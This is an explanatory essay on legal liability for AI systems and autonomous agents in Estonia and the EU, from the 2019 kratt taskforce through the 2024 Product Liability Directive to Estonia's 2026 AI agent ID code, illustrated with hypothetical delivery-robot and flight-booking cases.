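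The taskforce also argued that there were no known "super agents" able to operate independently and form their own intentions, so the law should continue to address humans. Kerikmäe and colleagues called such a machine a "superkratt" and thought it impossible in the near future. The taskforce's argument was reasonable in 2019, but advances in technology could make it outdated. Velsberg was careful to tell Palmer that Estonia did not need a kratt law "at this point".

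Even if a machine with its own intentions appeared, compensating the people it harmed would not require a new legal status. A dog has intentions its keeper did not choose, but the keeper can still be liable when it bites someone. The taskforce mentioned liability for animals as a possible model for especially sensitive uses of AI.

The taskforce's best argument was that giving AI a legal status would create "illusionary legal certainty" without solving the question of liability. It did not explain this at length, but it probably meant that in a case like that of the delivery robot with €50,000 in its account, the cyclist would know whom to sue but could still go largely unpaid.

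The argument is weaker for contracts, because the pocket-money register would give sellers useful information. The taskforce preferred to treat a kratt's actions as its user's, which leads to a different result for one of the robot's purchases.

| Event | Robot-agent with €200 of pocket money | Attribution to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot orders a €150 battery | Firm has to pay | Firm has to pay |
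| Robot then orders €90 wheels | Firm has to pay only if it approves | Firm has to pay |
| Robot injures a pedestrian | Ordinary liability of keeper or manufacturer | Ordinary liability of user or manufacturer |

Attribution is better for the wheel seller and worse for the firm, unless some other rule of contract law releases the firm. The pedestrian is in essentially the same position under both.

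### What the taskforce proposed instead

The taskforce took its firmest position on the state's liability. When a public body uses a kratt to perform its duties, the taskforce said, the law should attribute the kratt's actions to that body. The state could not escape liability by blaming the kratt's creator or an error in the data. If the public body had not taken sufficient measures to make sure that the kratt worked properly, the law would treat that body as having wrongfully caused the damage.

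The taskforce wanted the same principle of attribution to apply to private users. Kerikmäe and colleagues were more hesitant, writing only that such a general rule deserved consideration.

Attribution alone may not get the pedestrian compensation, because she might still have to prove fault. The taskforce said that those who benefit from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, even when the software is unpredictable. It relied largely on Estonia's existing rules on product liability and on strict liability for sources of increased danger.

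According to the proposal, there was no immediate need for a law that classed kratts as sources of increased danger. Judges would decide case by case, and there would be further study of systems that directly affect life and health. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because the pedestrian would face the same uncertainty as under the high-risk category that the Commission's experts later suggested.

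The taskforce suggested that voluntary or compulsory insurance could apply to devices and activities with increased risk and limited human control but did not draft a requirement.

It also called for a review of the burden of proof, because consumers might be technically unable to prove their case against a manufacturer. A manufacturer could also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on sale was not enough to discover the defect. That defence could matter a great deal for machines that learn. Kerikmäe and colleagues thought Estonia should wait for the results of the Commission's work on product liability before changing its own rules.

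In criminal law, the taskforce proposed widening the rule on committing a crime through an instrument. Kerikmäe and colleagues explain that under existing law, only a human could be the instrument an offender uses. The 2017 report had interpreted the rule more broadly, comparing the use of a machine to the use of a dog or a child. An explicit amendment would remove this doubt. If a company used a kratt to commit a crime, the law would attribute the act both to the company and to the manager or representative with the most immediate control over the kratt. The taskforce also wanted to make it a crime to create a kratt that endangers property or the environment.

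These changes could all be made within existing laws. Pilving and Mikiver reported that a bill was planned by June 2020 to amend the Administrative Procedure Act and other laws to allow wider use of AI.

The taskforce rejected a central register of autonomous systems as "unreasonable anticipatory regulation" and preferred open standards and information exchange. In the 2017 report, registration turned a robot into a robot-agent, so without that status the register lost its main purpose. But a rule that makes users responsible works only if victims can identify the user. A software agent that places orders online can't display its user's contact details on its side as a delivery robot can. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* reports that Estonia's planned agent code of 2026 is meant to identify the people or companies behind such agents.

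## AI liability in the EU and Estonia since 2020

### Parliament drops electronic personhood

In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a second resolution on liability for intelligent machines, and this time it saw no need to give AI systems legal personality. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted the text, which members passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament reasoned, much as the Commission's expert group had a year earlier, that somebody has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with an AI system that causes harm. Even where nobody can trace the harm to a particular human decision, it argued, the law can hold liable the people who create or control the risk. The draft regulation annexed to the resolution described AI systems as having "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

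Under that draft, operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable and would have needed insurance. An operator was anyone who had some control over the risk and benefited from the system. The delivery firm would have counted, and a company that kept supplying its robots with data and support remotely might have counted too. Operators of other AI systems would have had to pay unless they proved they were not at fault, and they could not have argued in their defence that the system had acted autonomously.

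The draft also capped compensation for victims of high-risk systems at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some financial losses. Everybody injured in the same incident would have shared the €2 million. The cyclist with losses of €400,000 would have recovered the full amount. If the robot had injured six people that badly, their losses would have totalled €2.4 million, and each would have received about €333,000. In 2017 Parliament had opposed such limits for personal injury, so the new text was worse for victims on this point.

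### The AI Liability Directive

The 2020 resolution was again only a request, and the Commission responded with a much weaker proposal. In September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault liability and made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The directive's main measure was a "presumption of causality", which addressed the difficulty of linking a person's carelessness to what an opaque system did afterwards.

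Suppose the manufacturer tells the delivery firm to keep its robots below walking pace near bus stops, the firm ignores this, and a robot hits the pedestrian. She would have had to show that the firm breached a duty meant to prevent such injuries, that the breach probably influenced the robot's movement, and that the movement injured her. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the movement, unless the firm proved otherwise. For systems not classed as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

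This would have helped her only if a firm had been careless. In the case that had worried Parliament in 2017, the robot learned to squeeze past people and nobody was careless, so there would have been no fault to connect to the injury. The Commission postponed that problem by promising to review after five years whether the EU needed strict liability and compulsory insurance.

The proposal made little progress. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was drafting the opinion of Parliament's internal market committee, thought it premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew it that October. Voss, who was steering the directive through Parliament, called the decision a strategic mistake, and consumer and civil society groups asked for new liability rules. The AI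 Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the safety of AI systems but does not provide compensation for victims.

Andrea Bertolini, a Pisa professor who had defended a functional form of electronic personality, wrote the study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee in July 2025. He recommended making a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk system. This would give victims one party to claim from, which was the main practical advantage of electronic personhood.

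### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU did agree on a new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A delivery robot sold in 2025 will therefore generally stay under the old rules even if it injures somebody in 2029.

Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether it is installed in a machine or runs in the cloud. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. The company that wrote the robot's navigation software can be liable as a component maker, alongside the robot's manufacturer.

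Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Estonia's product liability rules are in its Law of Obligations Act, and as of early December it was unclear whether Estonia would meet the deadline. A delay would matter to victims because a directive binds the state and does not by itself create duties for a private manufacturer. Estonian courts would have to interpret the existing rules in line with the directive as far as they could, and a victim who still lost out might have a claim against the state.

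### The pedestrian's claim

Suppose the delivery firm buys a new model of robot in March 2027, and Estonia has by then written the directive into its law. The robot learns to squeeze past people at bus stops, hits the pedestrian and breaks her wrist and her phone.

The claimant must first show that she suffered damage the directive covers. This includes injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health, and damage to private property, but not damage to a laptop she used only for work. The directive sets no minimum amount and no cap.

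The obvious defendant is the manufacturer. If it is outside the EU, the claimant can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, to the company that stored and shipped the robot. If several companies are liable, the claimant can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves.

She also needs evidence that the manufacturer holds. She makes her claim plausible with a witness and a video from the bus stop, then asks the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the robot's logs and test records. The court may limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

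If the manufacturer complies, she has to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court considers the robot's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

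The claimant must also prove that the defect caused her wrist injury. The court presumes this causal link if the injury is typical of the defect, such as an injury from a collision with a robot that passes people too closely. Technical complexity may make it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, for example if the logs are millions of numbers that no expert can interpret at a reasonable cost. The court then presumes whichever she cannot prove, as long as she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

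Finally, the manufacturer may argue that the robot had no defect when it left the factory. Under the 1985 directive, this was probably the best defence for the maker of a learning machine. It now fails if the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, including updates and machine learning, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the robot safe. If the delivery firm substantially modified the robot on its own initiative, the firm is liable as a manufacturer for what it changed.

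The manufacturer can also still argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that had concerned Estonia's taskforce. The relevant period now extends beyond the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a manufacturer that receives data from its robots every day will find this harder to prove. Member states may exclude the defence for particular kinds of product, under certain conditions.

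The pedestrian's chances of compensation are therefore much better than they were in 2017, even if nobody was careless. In several other cases, the directive does not apply or she has a claim but receives no money.

| Case | Under the new directive | What else the victim can try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot works as safely as people may expect but still injures her | No claim | Strict liability of the firm, where national law provides it |
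| Firm sends out a sound robot with brakes it has let wear down | No claim against the manufacturer | Fault claim against the firm |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | Manufacturer may have a defence | Strict liability of the firm, where national law provides it |
| Robot blocks a shop door and the shop loses a day's sales | No claim for purely financial loss | Fault claim, where national law protects such losses |
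| AI system discriminates against her or invades her privacy | No claim on that ground alone | Equality or data protection law |
| Every liable company is insolvent | Claim, but no money | A compensation scheme, if the state has one |

The first case matters most for the delivery robot, because some accidents will happen without any defect. The EU still has no general rule making the operator of a risky AI system strictly liable, although Parliament's 2020 draft contained one. In Estonia, whether the operator is strictly liable depends on whether a judge treats the robot as a source of increased danger. Delivery robots have needed insurance there since 2017, but this does not remove the uncertainty, because a liability insurer normally pays only if the firm is liable.

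The last case resembles the compensation fund in paragraph 59 of the 2017 resolution. The directive allows but does not require member states to set up or use such schemes.

### Estonia waits for the EU

Estonia's government decided in 2019 that a single kratt act was unnecessary, but the Justice Ministry soon returned to the idea of general rules. In August 2020 it published a legislative intent, a document that sets out a problem and possible solutions before anyone drafts a bill. Justiitsministeerium's *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (2020) covers "algorithmic systems", a wider term than kratt, because programs that do not learn can also harm people's rights. One of its examples was a faulty program in Sweden that stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people.

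The ministry was concerned mainly with fundamental rights and automated decisions by public bodies. It also wanted to protect those rights against high-risk private systems, but that is a separate issue from who compensates an injured pedestrian. Like the taskforce, it left private liability largely to existing Estonian law and whatever the EU might decide.

The ministry reopened the question of registering AI systems a year after the taskforce had dismissed a central register. Estonia aimed to have 50 AI systems in the public sector by 2020 but did not require them or their effects to be registered. The ministry argued that without a central overview, the state could not know which systems needed a legal basis or procedural safeguards.

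Estonia never passed the general law. According to Nyman-Metcalf, the government abandoned it in 2021, when the Commission announced its plans for an AI regulation, and took an active part in the EU negotiations instead. This was sensible for safety rules, which Estonia would otherwise have had to rewrite, but it also meant relying on the EU for compensation rules. The EU process produced a new product liability law but, after the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, no liability rules specific to the people who use AI.

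### The agent code

Estonia returned to the subject in 2026 because of software agents that act for their users online. On 17 June, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal for "AI ID codes" from his AI advisory board, Eesti.ai. According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), people, companies and organisations could give an agent limited powers without giving it access to all their data and services. An agent might be allowed only to view data, prepare a document or make payments up to a set amount.

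The government called this a digital identity for AI agents. Two days later, Euronews used the present tense in its headline, *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026), although the government had only agreed to develop a solution. As in 2017, the language made the plan sound more finished and closer to personhood than it was.

The economy ministry's bill reached other public bodies and interested parties in October. They had 12 days to respond, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers soon criticised the bill. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of comments. It found the draft incomplete and contradictory and thought adopting it as written could be dangerous, according to Daily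 Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which cites the public broadcaster ERR. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, and the only government body that did was the State Chancellery, which had published the June announcement.

Cybernetica's most important security objection came from its development manager, Arne Ansper, who argued that registering an agent does not make it safe. An agent's log-ins and signatures would have to be as secure as those Estonians already make with their ID cards and phones. This also matters for liability, because if a thief takes over an agent, the code will identify a person who did not authorise the agent's acts. A rule that automatically treated those acts as hers would be unfair.

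The government narrowed its original plan, which would have let both individuals and companies register agents and allowed one person to have several. Under the revised plan, only individuals can register agents, each person can register only one, and the government will assess how the system works before going further. This makes the trial safer but excludes delivery firms, which are more likely than private individuals to run many agents and cause damage with them.

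The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, but the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, still had to pass it. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the bill would amend the Public Information Act. Supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

### Whom an agent binds

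The code does not appear to give an agent any legal status. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, said that agents would not get identities of their own and that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. An agent with a code still has no property or obligations. The choice of statute supports this reading, since the Public Information Act deals with access to information and state databases, while other laws cover contracts, representation and damages.

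For the same reason, the code may not settle who has to honour an agent's transactions. Vahtras mentioned agents that look for cheap flights and buy them. Suppose a woman in Tallinn tells her agent to find a flight to Lisbon for less than €150, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for €480. The code can help establish that the agent was hers, but whether she has to pay depends on contract law.

If a court treats the order as her own, as the taskforce's rule of attribution suggests, she owes the airline €480 unless the law on mistakes releases her. If it treats the agent like a human representative who exceeded their authority, she can generally refuse the contract, unless she gave the airline reason to believe the agent had that authority. The first approach seems more likely for an agent that is legally a thing. She might recover the extra €330 from the agent's provider under their contract.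 The new Product Liability Directive would not help her, because her loss is purely financial.

A separate government project, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, deals with part of this. It has a budget of €1 million, runs until April 2028, and is working out how public services can check whom an agent represents and what it may do. It distinguishes between permission to read information, permission to act, and a person's approval or signature, and having one does not imply having the next. It also requires that people can withdraw an agent's authority. A similar distinction would help the airline, but the project is about public services.

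### The code and the earlier register

The agent code resembles the register that Estonia's advisers proposed in 2017 and its taskforce rejected in 2019, but it would serve a different purpose.

| | Robot-agent register, 2017 | Agent code, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the owner or user registers | An intelligent robot | One software agent per individual, at first |
| Effect on the machine's status | Limited legal capacity, capacity to act, or both | None apparent |
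| Main purpose | To let the robot make transactions within known limits | To show that an agent is acting, and for whom |
| Spending limits | Visible to anyone dealing with the robot | An aim in the June announcement |
| Compensation for injuries | From keepers, manufacturers and insurers | No change |

The taskforce had thought a central register premature, but that objection is much weaker now that the agents exist. People already use them to analyse email and review bank balances, as Vahtras pointed out in Daily Baltic, and may give an agent their credit card details so that it can make purchases. An airline may be unable to tell that it is dealing with software.

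The code would help with this only if people used it. The October draft let individuals register an agent, which suggests registration would be voluntary. Somebody who wants to hide behind an agent has good reason not to register. The 2017 register had a similar weakness, but an unregistered robot lacked the power to make contracts as an agent. Online services could create a comparable incentive to register by refusing agents without a code.

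The taskforce's premise that kratts are tools expressing human intentions fits purchasing agents less well than it fit the applications Estonia's public sector had in 2019. The woman who wanted a cheap flight intended to travel, but she did not choose the airline, the time or the price, and an agent with vaguer instructions might buy something she never thought about. It is hard to say that such a purchase expresses her intention. But she gave the agent the means to pay, could have limited what it spent and benefits when it works, and these are reasons for holding her responsible for the purchase whether or not the agent is a tool.
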